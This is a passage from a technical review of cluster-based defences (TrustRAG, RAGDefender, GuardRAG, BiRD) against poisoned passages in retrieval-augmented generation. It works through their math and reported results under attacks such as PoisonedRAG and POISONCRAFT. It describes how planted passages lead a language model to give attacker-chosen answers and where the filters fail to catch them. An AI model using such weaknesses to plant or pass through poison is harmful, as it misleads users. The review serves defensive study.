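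Zhou and colleagues tried their clustering stage with three encoders, BGE, SimCSE and BERT, and concluded that the encoder need not be chosen carefully, but their results support this only when the filter also checks word overlap with ROUGE-L. They measured detection by F1, which combines the share of poisoned passages caught with the share of deleted passages that were poisoned. With three poisoned passages injected per NQ question, the full filter scored 97 with BGE, 94 with SimCSE and 87 with BERT. Without the word-overlap check, the scores fell to 87, 72 and 63.

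## How do filters find and remove a suspicious cluster?

A cluster filter uses standard clustering methods to group the retrieved passages by the distances between their embeddings, then deletes the group that looks most like coordinated poison. Choosing which group to delete is harder than forming the groups, because relevant, unpoisoned passages can also form a tight group and most questions are not under attack. TrustRAG, RAGDefender and GuardRAG each pair a clustering method with a different rule for choosing. BiRD scores each passage by comparing rankings, without forming groups.

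### Clustering methods

Suppose five passages lie on a line at positions 0, 1, 2, 10 and 14, and the three on the left are poisoned.

K-means divides points into a number of groups that the user sets in advance. This number is also written k, though it has nothing to do with the k of top-k retrieval. The algorithm starts from k provisional centres and assigns each passage to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the mean of its passages, and repeats both steps until no passage changes group. This reduces the sum of squared distances

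Σᵢ Σ ‖x − μᵢ‖² (the inner sum runs over the passages x in group i)

where μᵢ is the centre of group i. With k = 2, the smallest sum comes from the groups {0, 1, 2} and {10, 14}. The last two passages are 4 apart, but with only two groups K-means has nowhere better to put them. It would return two groups even if no passages were close together.

Agglomerative clustering starts with each passage in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. Under average linkage, the distance between two groups is the average over all pairs that take one passage from each. Merging stops at a chosen number of groups or a distance threshold. With a threshold of 3, the passages at 0 and 1 merge, and the one at 2 joins them at an average distance of 1.5. The next closest groups, 10 and 14, are 4 apart, so merging stops with {0, 1, 2}, {10} and {14}.

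DBSCAN needs a radius and a minimum number of passages. A passage is a core point if at least that many passages, itself included, lie within the radius. Core points within the radius of each other form a cluster together with their neighbours, and DBSCAN labels everything else as noise. With a radius of 1.5 and a minimum of three, the passage at 1 is a core point and forms a cluster with those at 0 and 2, while those at 10 and 14 are noise. DBSCAN can link passages through a chain of close neighbours, so the two ends of a cluster may be far apart.

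All three methods find the poisoned group in this easy case and differ only in how they treat the other passages. Kim and colleagues chose agglomerative clustering for RAGDefender because K-means works best on round groups, whereas poisoned and honest groups can differ in shape and size. Jiao and colleagues chose it for GuardRAG because it can use a distance threshold instead of a fixed number of groups. Both teams got worse results with DBSCAN.

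### TrustRAG: two groups and a check on wording

TrustRAG first applies K-means with k = 2 to the embeddings of the retrieved passages. If several passages are poisoned, Zhou and colleagues expect them to fall into one group and the clean passages into the other. TrustRAG suspects the group with the higher internal similarity. Because K-means always returns two groups, there is a suspect group even when no passage is poisoned, or when only one is, and that one may be grouped with clean passages. Always deleting the suspect group would therefore remove many clean passages.

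A check on wording limits this damage. It uses the ROUGE-L score. If two texts have m and n words, and the longest sequence they share in the same order (gaps are allowed) has L words, the usual balanced form of the score is

ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

"Tim Cook is the CEO of OpenAI" and "The CEO of OpenAI is Tim Cook" have seven words each. Their longest shared sequence is "the CEO of OpenAI", which is four words in each sentence, so they score 8/14, or 0.57. "Sam Altman has led OpenAI since 2019" shares only one word with either and scores 0.14. The filter deletes a group with high scores, because they suggest that its passages are versions of one text. It keeps a group with low scores, because the group may mix poisoned and clean passages.

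Zhou and colleagues accept that this check lets a lone poisoned passage through. They designed the first stage to keep the clean passages in that case and leave the poisoned one for the second stage, where the language model generates text about the question from its training alone, compares it with the surviving passages, and sets aside those that conflict or are irrelevant. The model then answers from whichever source it rates as more reliable, the generated text or the passages. The whole procedure takes three model calls instead of one.

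K-means also splits a retrieved set into two groups when every passage in it is poisoned. If the filter deleted only one group, the model would receive only poisoned passages. Zhou and colleagues measured a low attack success rate (ASR) for the first stage alone when all five retrieved passages could be poisoned, which implies that the filter often deletes both groups.

The wording check fails when honest passages share more wording with each other than the poisoned ones do. In the Macungie case, the two honest passages with almost the same wording score about 0.71 by the formula above, while the first two poisoned passages score about 0.36. If K-means had put each pair in its own group, the check would have favoured deleting the honest pair. This is one unusual example, and Zhou and colleagues found the opposite pattern overall.

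### RAGDefender: first how many, then which

RAGDefender uses clustering only to estimate how many passages are poisoned. It then uses a separate ranking to choose which passages to remove. If the clustering puts a poisoned passage in the wrong group, the estimate may still be about right, and the ranking can still pick out the poisoned passages. The embeddings come from Stella, a general-purpose encoder.

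The estimate has one version for single-hop questions, which a single passage can answer, and another for multi-hop questions, which require facts from several passages.

For a single-hop question, agglomerative clustering divides the n retrieved passages into two groups, and n_min is the size of the smaller one. Poison could make up either group, so RAGDefender uses vocabulary to choose between them. It scores words by TF-IDF, a measure that rises with a word's frequency in a passage and falls with the number of passages that contain it. It then takes the five highest-scoring words and counts the passages that contain more than half of them, which means at least three. If this count is N_terms, the estimated number of poisoned passages is

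N_adv = n_min, if N_terms ≤ n/2

N_adv = n − n_min, if N_terms > n/2

When most passages share the key words, the formula treats the larger group as poisoned. Otherwise it treats the smaller group as poisoned.

Kim and colleagues illustrate this with the question "Where is the capital of France?" Four poisoned passages name Marseille, Strasbourg, Toulouse and Nice as the capital. The fifth passage, which is clean, describes Paris as the heart of France. Clustering puts the four poisoned passages in one group and the clean one in the other, so n_min is 1. The example uses three key words ("capital", "France" and "city") instead of five. Each poisoned passage contains at least two of them, and the clean one only "France". N_terms is therefore 4, which is more than half of the five passages, so the estimate is 5 − 1 = 4. A majority filter would have deleted the Paris passage instead.

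The four passages in this example disagree about the answer, so their similarity comes from a shared topic and sentence pattern. The word "France" appears in all five passages, so the simplest form of TF-IDF would give it a score of zero. Because it ranks second here, the implementation must use a variant that keeps words found in every passage. The key words can therefore simply be the topic of the question, which unpoisoned passages share too.

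Under the single-hop formula, RAGDefender always removes at least one passage and keeps at least one. Neither of the two groups can be empty, so n_min is between 1 and n/2, and N_adv is between 1 and n − 1 in either case. With five passages, RAGDefender removes between one and four, even if none are poisoned or all five are.

Kim and colleagues assume that the retrieved set contains at least one clean passage, so keeping one is reasonable in their setting. But the formula also removes at least one passage from every clean set, which is harder to justify, and it can remove far more. Suppose a clean search returns five passages that all contain "capital", "France" and "Paris", and clustering separates one from the other four. If those words are among the five key words, N_terms is 5 and the formula removes four clean passages. Their single-hop tests mostly avoid this problem because each question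 has one passage with the answer and several that are only loosely related. It's more likely when many good sources discuss the same fact.

The multi-hop version uses no clustering. The passages needed for a multi-hop question can be about different things, so Kim and colleagues expect honest passages to be scattered and poisoned ones to be concentrated. For each passage, RAGDefender computes the mean and the median of its cosine similarities to all the other passages. A passage counts towards N_adv if both conditions hold:

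- its mean similarity is above the average of these means across the retrieved set
- its median similarity is above the median of these medians

This version can leave every passage in place. If only two passages are retrieved, their similarity scores are equal, so neither is above average and N_adv is 0. With more passages, ordinary variation will usually push at least one above both levels, even in a clean set.

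The formula also limits N_adv to half the passages, because no more than half of a set of numbers can lie above their median. One test by Kim and colleagues has two honest and eight poisoned passages per question. According to the formula, RAGDefender can remove at most five of these ten, so at least three poisoned passages should remain. They nevertheless report a low ASR, which the printed formula does not explain.

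An operator also has to know which version to apply. Live users ask both kinds of question, whereas Kim and colleagues assign one version to each question set. In the France example, they instead justify the single-hop version by a gap in the passages' similarity to the question, which drops from 0.649 for the fourth passage to 0.595 for the fifth. A rule based on such gaps could run automatically, but it would measure the drop in retrieval scores, not the number of facts the question needs.

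Once RAGDefender has an estimate, it computes the cosine similarity of every pair of passages and keeps the most similar pairs. The number of pairs it keeps is

N_pairs = max(1, N_adv (N_adv − 1) / 2)

which is the number of pairs that N_adv passages can form. Each passage then receives the sum of its squared similarities over the pairs in which it appears, and squares of negative similarities count as negative. RAGDefender deletes the N_adv passages with the highest totals. In the France example, the four poisoned passages form six pairs, and these are the six most similar pairs in the set. The Paris passage appears in none of them, scores zero and survives.

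The ranking is less reliable when N_adv is 1. RAGDefender then uses only the closest pair of passages, and both have the same score, so the formula does not determine which one to delete. If the set contains one poisoned passage and both passages in the closest pair are honest, the poisoned passage is certain to survive. On a clean set, deleting one of the pair does fairly little harm because the passage most like it remains.

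### GuardRAG: a threshold from the largest gap

GuardRAG sets a new distance threshold for each question and does not fix the number of groups or poisoned passages. Jiao and colleagues prefer this to a fixed threshold because the distances between passages vary considerably across question sets.

The filter first doubles the retrieval depth, usually from five passages to ten. This brings in more honest passages to compare with the poison and to support the answer once the poison is removed. The filter then removes near-duplicates. If two passages have a cosine similarity of 0.98 or more (a straight-line distance of 0.2 or less), it keeps only the higher-ranked one. Exact copies of a single page, whether honest or poisoned, therefore can't form a cluster at the next step.

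The filter next embeds the remaining passages with the BGE encoder and finds the distance from each passage to its nearest neighbour:

δⱼ = the smallest distance from passage j to any other passage

It sorts these distances from smallest to largest, finds the largest gap between consecutive values, and sets the threshold τ at the midpoint of that gap. If several poisoned passages lie close together and the clean ones are scattered, τ separates the small distances of the poisoned passages from the large distances of the clean ones.

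If the midpoint is above 0.702, the filter sets the threshold τ to 0 rather than to 0.702, so no passages merge and the filter deletes nothing. Jiao and colleagues derived this limit from clean results for 300 questions, 100 from each of their three question sets. The average distance between passages retrieved for the same question was 0.877, and they set the limit at 80% of that. Another encoder would need its own limit.

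Agglomerative clustering with average linkage then merges passages until the closest groups are further apart than τ. Only groups of three or more are eligible for deletion. Each receives a suspicion score:

S = cos(q, μ) · log(|C| + 1) · 1 / (σ + ε)

Here q is the question's embedding, μ is the centre of the group, |C| is the number of passages in it, and σ is their average distance from the centre. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The filter deletes only the group with the highest score.

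Tightness affects the score much more than size does. Increasing a group from three passages to five multiplies the logarithm by only 1.29, whereas halving the average distance from the centre roughly doubles the score. The score has no cut-off, so if only one group has three or more passages, the filter deletes it however low its score.

Suppose that seven passages, A to G, remain after the near-duplicates have gone, and that A, B and C are poisoned. The distances to their nearest neighbours are:

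| Passage | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

The largest gap is 0.47, between 0.33 and 0.80. Its midpoint gives the threshold

τ = (0.33 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.565

This is below 0.702, so clustering goes ahead. A and B are 0.30 apart and merge first. C is 0.33 from one of them, say A, so it is at most 0.33 + 0.30 = 0.63 from B. Its average distance from the pair is therefore at most 0.48, which is below the threshold, so C joins them. D, E, F and G are each more than 0.80 from every other passage, so they stay separate. The filter deletes {A, B, C}, the only group of three, and passes the four honest passages to the model.

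If C is instead an honest passage whose nearest neighbour is 0.80 away, the largest gap runs from 0.30 to 0.80 and the threshold is 0.55. A and B still merge, but their group has only two members, so it isn't eligible for deletion. Both poisoned passages reach the model even though the clustering correctly separated them from the rest. GuardRAG can delete one or two poisoned passages only if they share a group with honest ones.

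Jiao and colleagues give a real example with a similar pattern. The question is what title the IFFHS, which keeps football statistics, gave Kasper Schmeichel's father in 1992. The correct answer is "World's Best Goalkeeper", but five poisoned passages say "World's Best Defender". Their nearest-neighbour distances range from 0.32 to 0.36, while those of the other five passages range from 0.61 to 0.95. The poisoned passages fall below the threshold of 0.486 and form one group, so the filter removes exactly those five.

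A single irrelevant passage can strongly affect the threshold. If the most isolated passage in this example had been 1.05 from its nearest neighbour instead of 0.95, the largest gap would have been the one just below that distance. The midpoint of that gap would have been about 0.92, which is above the limit, so the filter would have left all five poisoned passages in place.

In the Macungie case, an irrelevant page of apartment listings was 0.82 from its nearest neighbour, while each of the nine relevant passages had a neighbour within 0.58. The midpoint was 0.697, just below the limit, and the threshold was loose enough to merge all nine relevant passages, which the filter then deleted. If the listings page had been only slightly farther from its nearest neighbour, at 0.84, the midpoint would have passed 0.702 and the filter would have deleted nothing.

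The same mechanism can remove honest passages from a clean set. If five honest passages lie moderately close together and two others lie further away, the largest gap separates the five from the two. If the midpoint is below 0.702, the five can merge and become the group to delete. GuardRAG does not require them to be closer together than honest passages usually are. It also gives higher scores to large, compact groups near the question, and good sources that agree can form such groups just as poisoned passages can.

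### BiRD: comparing rankings in both directions

BiRD compares the ranking of passages for the question with the ranking for each retrieved passage, because Gao and colleagues found that the two rankings are more similar when the retrieved passage is poisoned.

BiRD first uses the usual search to retrieve the top 20 passages for the question, which form the forward ranking. Each passage's forward score r is its similarity to the question, as measured by the retriever. BiRD then uses each of the 20 passages as a query and retrieves the top 20 other passages from the collection, which form that passage's backward ranking.

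The backward score ρ is Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings. It covers only the passages that appear in both:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (m (m² − 1))

Here m is the number of shared passages, and d is the difference between a passage's positions in the two rankings. The score ranges from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones if the shared passages are renumbered from 1 to m in each ranking. If the rankings share fewer than two passages, BiRD sets ρ to 0.

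The two scores combine into one:

S = r / (1 − ρ)

BiRD keeps passages with a combined score S of at most 2.5 and deletes the rest. For example, a passage might have a similarity of 0.8 to the question and a backward ranking that shares five passages with the forward ranking. If the two rankings differ only in the order of the first two passages, the squared rank differences add up to 2, ρ is 0.9 and S is 8, so BiRD deletes the passage. If the backward ranking instead lists the same five in the order 3, 5, 1, 4, 2, the squared differences add up to 26, ρ is −0.3 and S is about 0.62, so BiRD keeps the passage.

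Division makes the score rise steeply as the rankings approach agreement. The less similar a passage is to the question, the more closely the rankings must agree before BiRD removes it. At a similarity of 0.8, ρ must exceed 0.68, and at 0.5 it must exceed 0.80.

The printed formula could make BiRD delete an unpoisoned passage because its ranking barely overlaps with the question's. If the two rankings share exactly two passages, ρ is 1 when those passages appear in the same order and −1 when they don't. When ρ is 1, 1 − ρ is zero, so the score is infinite and BiRD deletes the passage. Requiring more than two shared passages would avoid this problem.

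The cut-off of 2.5 also works only if similarities are on the scale of a cosine. On ANCE, one of the retrievers that Gao and colleagues used, Ben-Tov and Sharif measured dot products of around 700. Because 1 − ρ is never more than 2, a passage with that similarity would score at least 350, and BiRD would delete it and every other passage on that scale. Gao and colleagues must therefore have used cosines or some other rescaling in their tests on ANCE. They chose 2.5 by experiment and suggest that operators set the value from the scores of poisoned passages made with a known attack. This requires examples of poison, whereas GuardRAG's limit comes from clean passages.

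BiRD needs twenty further searches per question, though a system can run them in parallel. Gao and colleagues also suggest computing the similarities between all passages in advance. For the Natural Questions collection, the full table would have about seven trillion entries. The backward rankings need only the top 20 neighbours of each passage, which would take far less space to store, but the operator would have to update these lists whenever new passages arrived.

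### Assumptions and behaviour on clean sets

Because BiRD scores passages individually, it can in principle remove a lone poisoned passage and keep all the honest ones. The other filters rely on comparisons between poisoned passages, with different requirements:

| Filter | Number of groups | Smallest group it can delete | Encoder | Behaviour on a clean set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustRAG, first stage | Always two | Two, since word overlap needs a pair | Tested with BGE, SimCSE and BERT | Keeps everything if the wording differs enough |
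| RAGDefender, single-hop | Always two | One | Stella | Always removes at least one passage |
| RAGDefender, multi-hop | None | One passage | Stella | Removes between none and half |
| GuardRAG | Depends on the threshold | Three | BGE | Removes near-duplicates, then any eligible group with the highest score |
| BiRD | None | One passage | The retriever's own | Removes every passage that scores above 2.5 |

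The last column matters for everyday use because an operator who cannot tell which questions are under attack has to run the filter on all of them. With five retrieved passages, the single-hop version of RAGDefender removes at least 20% of the honest passages in a clean set, whatever the encoder. GuardRAG can leave a clean set untouched, but if it deletes a group from ten honest passages, it removes at least 30% of them.

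## How much poison do cluster filters remove, and how many honest passages go with it?

Cluster filters remove most of the poison when a published attack places several poisoned passages in the retrieved set. GuardRAG deleted between 87% and 100% of the poisoned passages and at most 10% of the honest ones under three such attacks. Other filters deleted a larger share of honest passages, and both TrustRAG and GuardRAG delete more of them when there is no attack. The attacks tested add at least two poisoned passages per question and are not designed to evade the filter.

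### How far attack success falls

Zhou and colleagues tested TrustRAG's clustering stage on its own, without the later stage in which the language model checks the passages. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the answers, and the retriever returned five passages per question. Each cell gives the attack success rate (ASR) without a defence, followed by the rate with the clustering stage:

| Poisoned passages added per question | NQ | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
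|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93% → 2% | 94% → 2% | 93% → 6% |
| 3 | 97% → 3% | 94% → 3% | 94% → 7% |
| 4 | 98% → 19% | 97% → 12% | 96% → 18% |
| 5 | 98% → 6% | 99% → 6% | 97% → 7% |

The filter does worst with four poisoned passages on every question set. The paper doesn't explain this, but groups that mix honest and poisoned passages are a likely cause. If K-means puts the one honest passage together with a poisoned one, the pair shares little wording and passes the ROUGE-L check. With five poisoned passages there may be no honest passage to mix with, and with three the two honest passages can form their own group. On NQ, GPT-4o and Mistral Nemo 12B also have their highest ASRs with four poisoned passages, at 15% and 18% compared with at most 6% for the other counts, so the fault is more likely in the filter than in the answering model.

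Clustering also matters within the full TrustRAG procedure. When Zhou and colleagues removed it but kept the later checks by the language model, the attack success rate on NQ was between 28% and 41% for two to five poisoned passages. With clustering, it was 1% or 2%.

Kim and colleagues tested RAGDefender with far more poison, giving each NQ question one passage that contained the answer, four that were only loosely related, and 5 to 30 that were poisoned. With 20 poisoned passages, RAGDefender cut the ASR for Gemini 1.5 Pro from 89% to 2%. RobustRAG cut it to 69%, and Discern-and-Answer, which trains a model to spot conflicts between passages, to 24%. With GPT-4o, RAGDefender held the ASR to 3% against each of three attacks: one that plants typing errors, one that injects misleading text written by a language model, and PoisonedRAG.

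RAGDefender's results were much less even inside other RAG frameworks. Kim and colleagues used LLaMA 7B and the Contriever retriever in all three frameworks, with six poisoned passages for every honest one:

| Framework | NQ | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlendedRAG | 89% → 62% | 94% → 45% | 87% → 78% |
| REPLUG | 76% → 11% | 81% → 32% | 66% → 14% |
| SELF-RAG | 73% → 5% | 62% → 24% | 57% → 10% |

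The filter hardly helped BlendedRAG on MS MARCO, where accuracy rose only from 26% to 29%. The paper gives no reason. All the frameworks used the same model and retriever, so the difference probably comes from how each one selects passages or passes them to the model. In the other two frameworks, the filter left the highest ASR on HotpotQA, where RAGDefender's multi-hop formula can delete at most half of the retrieved set. With two honest and twelve poisoned passages, at least five poisoned ones should remain.

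To test GuardRAG, Jiao and colleagues added five poisoned passages per question and retrieved ten passages. Under black-box PoisonedRAG, the filter cut the ASR for Llama 2 13B from 77–87% to 2–8%, depending on the question set. GPT-4o was harder to mislead even without the filter, and its ASR fell from 23–40% to 0–8%. The comparison with other defences is less informative because some did worse than no defence. InstructRAG, which has the model explain how the passages support an answer, raised GPT-4o's ASR on HotpotQA from 30% to 87%.

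BiRD stops fewer attacks. Gao and colleagues tested it on all 27 combinations of three question sets, three retrievers and three language models. The ASR of PoisonedRAG averaged 87% without a defence and 23% with BiRD, with individual BiRD results ranging from 6% to 51%. The paper's abstract gives the largest reduction as 54%, but its results include a drop of 87 percentage points, from 93% to 6%, for Mistral 7B with the ANCE retriever on NQ.

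BiRD had no measurable effect on prompt injection, in which the planted text contains instructions for the model. Across the nine combinations on NQ, the attack success rate (ASR) averaged 25% both with and without the filter.

### No direct comparison between the filters

The published numbers can't be used to rank the four filters, because none of the papers lists another cluster filter among its main baselines and the filters were tested on different numbers of passages. Jiao and colleagues describe TrustRAG as related work, but they compare GuardRAG only with RobustRAG, InstructRAG and ReliabilityRAG. Gao and colleagues use the same three baselines. TrustRAG receives 5 passages, GuardRAG 10, BiRD 20, and RAGDefender 25 in the test that produced its best-known result.

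Two of the papers compare clustering methods inside a single filter. Kim and colleagues ran RAGDefender with three methods on NQ, with four poisoned passages for every honest one. Averaged over six language models, the attack success rate was 6% with agglomerative clustering, 16% with K-means and 44% with DBSCAN. The K-means result is not evidence against TrustRAG, which also uses that method, because RAGDefender uses the clusters only to estimate how many passages to delete.

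When Kim and colleagues replaced that estimate with a fixed rule that deleted half of the retrieved passages, the average ASR at six poisoned passages per honest one rose from 5% with the complete filter to 52%. The first stage alone gave 34%.

Jiao and colleagues compared how many poisoned and honest passages different clustering methods removed. On MS MARCO, GuardRAG with agglomerative clustering removed 95% of the poisoned passages and 10% of the honest ones, while DBSCAN removed 48% of the honest ones. Mean Shift, which finds peaks in the density of points, consistently missed more poisoned passages.

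How much a filter removes depends on its threshold as well as its method. At a fixed merging distance of 0.4, GuardRAG removed only 18% of the poison on MS MARCO. At 0.6 it removed 83%, but it also removed 24% of the honest passages. Setting the distance separately for each question removed more poison than either fixed value, and well under 24% of the honest passages.

### Filtering, or the model's memory?

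NQ is a poor test of whether a filter spares honest passages, because Llama 3.1 8B answers 70% of the questions correctly from memory. With five poisoned passages per question, its accuracy after TrustRAG's clustering stage was 67%.

The paper leaves it unclear how many honest passages the filter received. Zhou and colleagues say they used PoisonedRAG without the target question, and they report that poison made up only 48% of the retrieved NQ passages for that version when they added five poisoned passages. But when they added one, poison made up 10.8% of the retrieved passages, so it can have reached the top five for at most 54% of the questions, yet the undefended Llama system gave the attacker's answer to 73%. Unless the model produced many of those false answers without the poison, the 10.8% and 73% figures must come from different set-ups.

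The result is clearer on HotpotQA. When Zhou and colleagues added three poisoned passages per question, nearly all of them reached the top five, which left about two honest passages. After the clustering stage, the attack success rate was 3% and accuracy was 72%. The same model scores 38% from memory and 71% with clean retrieval, so it must have been using honest passages that the filter kept.

GuardRAG's results on HotpotQA also depend on keeping honest text. With three poisoned passages and Llama 2 13B, Jiao and colleagues varied the retrieval depth and the filtering separately:

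| Passages retrieved | Filter | ASR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | 76% | 22% |
| 10 | None | 74% | 26% |
| 5 | Clustering and deletion | 8% | 60% |
| 10 | Full GuardRAG | 3% | 86% |

Retrieving more passages helped little until the filter removed the poison, after which the additional honest passages raised accuracy by 26 points.

String matching makes some of the other results harder to interpret. For GPT-4o on HotpotQA, GuardRAG removed all of the poisoned passages, yet the attack success rate (ASR) was still 8%. Those matches can't have come from poison in the model's context, so even a perfect filter would not bring the ASR to zero.

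The problem is larger in the BiRD tests, where accuracy makes the undefended system look far more reliable than it was. With Contriever on NQ, the undefended Llama 3.1 8B system had an ASR of 85% and an accuracy of 76%, so at least 61% of its answers contained both the false answer and the correct one. BiRD lowered the ASR to 19% but raised accuracy only to 82%.

### Honest passages lost during an attack

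Jiao and colleagues report both removal rates for GuardRAG, with five poisoned passages per question. The ASR in the last column is an average over six language models:

| Attack | Question set | Poison removed | Honest passages removed | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | NQ | 100% | 6% | 0.8% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | HotpotQA | 100% | 3% | 4.0% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | MS MARCO | 95% | 10% | 8.0% |
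| PoisonedRAG, white-box | NQ | 98% | 2% | 5.7% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | HotpotQA | 99% | 1% | 6.0% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | MS MARCO | 87% | 8% | 16.2% |
| POISONCRAFT | NQ | 98% | 0% | 4.5% |
| POISONCRAFT | HotpotQA | 99% | 0% | 2.2% |
| POISONCRAFT | MS MARCO | 99% | 1% | 2.7% |

GuardRAG's filter is least effective against PoisonedRAG on MS MARCO, where the poisoned passages are closer to the honest ones than the honest ones are to each other. POISONCRAFT, whose poisoned passages form tight groups, is the easiest to filter, and GuardRAG removes it while discarding almost no honest passages.

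TrustRAG's clustering stage also discards honest passages most often on MS MARCO. With three poisoned passages per question and the BGE encoder, it removed 7% of the honest passages on NQ, 16% on HotpotQA and 27% on MS MARCO. Zhou and colleagues set the cut-offs at 0.25 for ROUGE-L and 0.85 for cosine similarity. The cosine cut-off isn't far above the typical similarity between honest passages in BGE's embeddings.

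Kim and colleagues tested RAGDefender on NQ questions with 20 poisoned and five honest passages each. The filter estimates how many passages are poisoned and deletes that many. Its estimate averaged 21.4, so it must have deleted an average of at least 1.4 honest passages per question, or 28% of them. The paper also reports a detection rate of 94%. If that is the share of poisoned passages deleted, the filter removed an average of 18.8 poisoned passages and 2.6 honest ones per question, or 52% of the honest passages.

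Kim and colleagues nevertheless call such errors rare. They found that RAGDefender wrongly grouped honest passages as poisoned in only 0.54% of cases when half the passages were poisoned. That figure comes from a much milder attack, and it may count first-stage grouping errors rather than final deletions.

Losing half of the honest passages did little damage in this test. GPT-4o still answered between 73% and 75% of the questions correctly, which is possible because only one of the five honest passages contained the answer. The honest removal rate counts every lost passage equally, whether it was irrelevant or the only useful one, so a filter with a high rate can do less harm than one with a low rate.

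### The cost when nobody is attacking

GuardRAG removed 3% of honest HotpotQA passages under black-box PoisonedRAG, but 11.4% in a test where none of the retrieved passages were poisoned. Such a difference is likely because GuardRAG deletes one group of passages, which usually consists of poison during an attack but can only consist of honest passages when the set is clean.

TrustRAG follows the same pattern. These honest removal rates are for its clustering stage with the BGE encoder:

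| Question set | Three poisoned passages | Clean set | Clean set, without the wording check |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 7% | 12% | 49% |
| HotpotQA | 16% | 19% | 50% |
| MS MARCO | 27% | 33% | 52% |

Without the wording check, the filter deletes about half of every clean set. The check prevents most of these deletions on NQ but a much smaller share on MS MARCO.

Losing these passages affected the answers surprisingly little. For Llama 3.1 8B with clean retrieval, the clustering stage lowered accuracy from 71% to 65% on NQ and from 71% to 70% on HotpotQA. On MS MARCO, where it removed a third of the passages, accuracy rose from 79% to 81%. Differences of a few points could be chance on question sets this small, but the remaining passages evidently often contained the answer. Adding TrustRAG's later stage, which also draws on the model's own knowledge, raised clean accuracy on NQ to 82%.

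Kim and colleagues report that RAGDefender similarly did little harm to accuracy on clean NQ questions. Accuracy fell by 2% for Gemini and did not fall measurably for the other models, and the filter identified the passage with the answer in 97% of cases. The test favours the filter, since it could remove four of the five passages without losing the answer.

BiRD lowers clean accuracy considerably more, by an average of 11 points. Accuracy fell in 26 of the 27 combinations and stayed level in the other. The largest drop was 22 points, from 81% to 59%, for Qwen 2.5 7B with the ANCE retriever on MS MARCO. Gao and colleagues don't report how many honest passages BiRD removes.

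Part of this loss comes from the way BiRD combines its two scores. In a test on NQ, deleting passages based only on their similarity to the question left an ASR of 53% and an accuracy of 68%. Deleting them based only on the agreement between rankings gave an ASR of 44% and an accuracy of 70%. Using the combined score lowered the ASR to 16% but also lowered accuracy to 62%.

All of these figures come from the filters' designers. In an outside test, RAG Security Bench, Zhang and colleagues found that TrustRAG usually blocked the attacks, but accuracy often dropped by more than 20%, and the filter often deleted every retrieved passage, including the honest ones. Because TrustRAG can delete both of its groups, it can delete every passage in a clean set if the passages are similar enough in meaning and wording.

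### When honest sources agree

Jiao and colleagues tested this kind of resemblance directly. They ran GuardRAG on clean retrieval, then added near-identical copies of correct passages, and in a third test used paraphrases of them instead:

| Retrieved set | Accuracy | Honest passages removed | Near-duplicates removed per question | Passages deleted as a cluster per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
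| Unmodified | 90% | 11.4% | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| With near-identical copies | 90% | 27.2% | 2.22 | 0.50 |
| With paraphrases | 72% | 35.6% | 0.00 | 3.56 |

The removal rate for honest passages more than doubled, but the copies did no harm. GuardRAG's near-duplicate step keeps one version of each passage, which preserves the information.

Paraphrases pass that step but are still similar enough to form a cluster afterwards. The filter then deletes the whole cluster, which can remove every statement of the correct answer. Accuracy was 18 points lower than on the unmodified sets.

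This kind of agreement is common outside experiments. Several newspapers may rewrite the same news agency report, and reference sites often describe a town or a person in nearly the same words.

Tests can overstate how well cluster filters work if their honest passages are only loosely related. On MS MARCO, Kim and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.976 between poisoned passages and 0.309 between honest ones. Jiao and colleagues reported distances that correspond to a cosine of about 0.77 for honest passages retrieved from the same collection. The two teams used different encoders, which may account for much of the difference. Almost any clustering method can easily find a gap as wide as the one Kim and colleagues measured, but the gap is probably narrower when an operator's sources agree with each other.

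Cluster filters also tend to remove honest passages where filtering is least needed. A question is hard to poison when many honest passages support the correct answer, but those passages are the most likely to form a tight group and be filtered out.

### How rare attacks change the balance

Suppose that an operator runs GuardRAG on 1,000 questions and that an attacker has targeted one of them with five poisoned passages. At best, the filter removes all five. On the other 999 questions, it deletes an average of 0.80 honest passages as suspicious clusters, if they behave like the unmodified clean sets in the test by Jiao and colleagues. That comes to

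999 × 0.80 ≈ 799

honest passages for at most five poisoned ones. Near-duplicates would add about 340 more, though their removal does little harm.

More generally, let a be the share of questions under attack, p the number of poisoned passages removed per attacked question, and h the number of honest passages removed per clean question. Leaving aside honest passages lost on the attacked questions, the share of deleted passages that are poisoned is

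a p / (a p + (1 − a) h)

With p = 5 and h = 0.80, this gives:

| Share of questions under attack | Share of deleted passages that are poisoned |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 6% |
| 10% | 41% |
| 14% | 50% |

The filter would delete as many poisoned passages as honest ones only if about one question in seven were under attack. If the honest sources resembled the paraphrased sets, h would be 3.56, and the filter would delete more than 3,500 honest passages to remove the five poisoned ones.

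GuardRAG never deletes a cluster of fewer than three passages, so an average of 0.80 deleted passages per clean question means that it deletes a cluster for at most 266 of the 999 clean questions (27%). An alert for each deletion would still be almost useless as a sign of an attack, because that many clean questions could set one off.

Counting removed passages also overstates the harm when the remaining ones still contain the answer. The number of correct answers lost is a better measure, and it varies widely between filters. At BiRD's average loss of 11 points, 1,000 mostly clean questions would yield about 110 fewer correct answers, while the filter would prevent at most one false answer chosen by the attacker. For TrustRAG's clustering stage with Llama 3.1 8B, the loss would be about 60 answers on NQ and none on MS MARCO. An operator might accept such a loss where one planted answer could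 do serious damage, for example in advice about drug doses, but probably not in a general search assistant that attackers seldom target.

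## When is the outlier, and not the cluster, the suspect?

The outlier is the better suspect when clean passages make up most of the retrieved set and lie closer to each other than to the poisoned ones. A majority filter relies on both conditions. It keeps the main group of retrieved passages and drops the rest, the opposite of what a cluster filter does. It can catch a lone poisoned passage, which most cluster filters miss. But if the poisoned passages form the main group, the filter passes only those to the model.

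### The same distances, two readings

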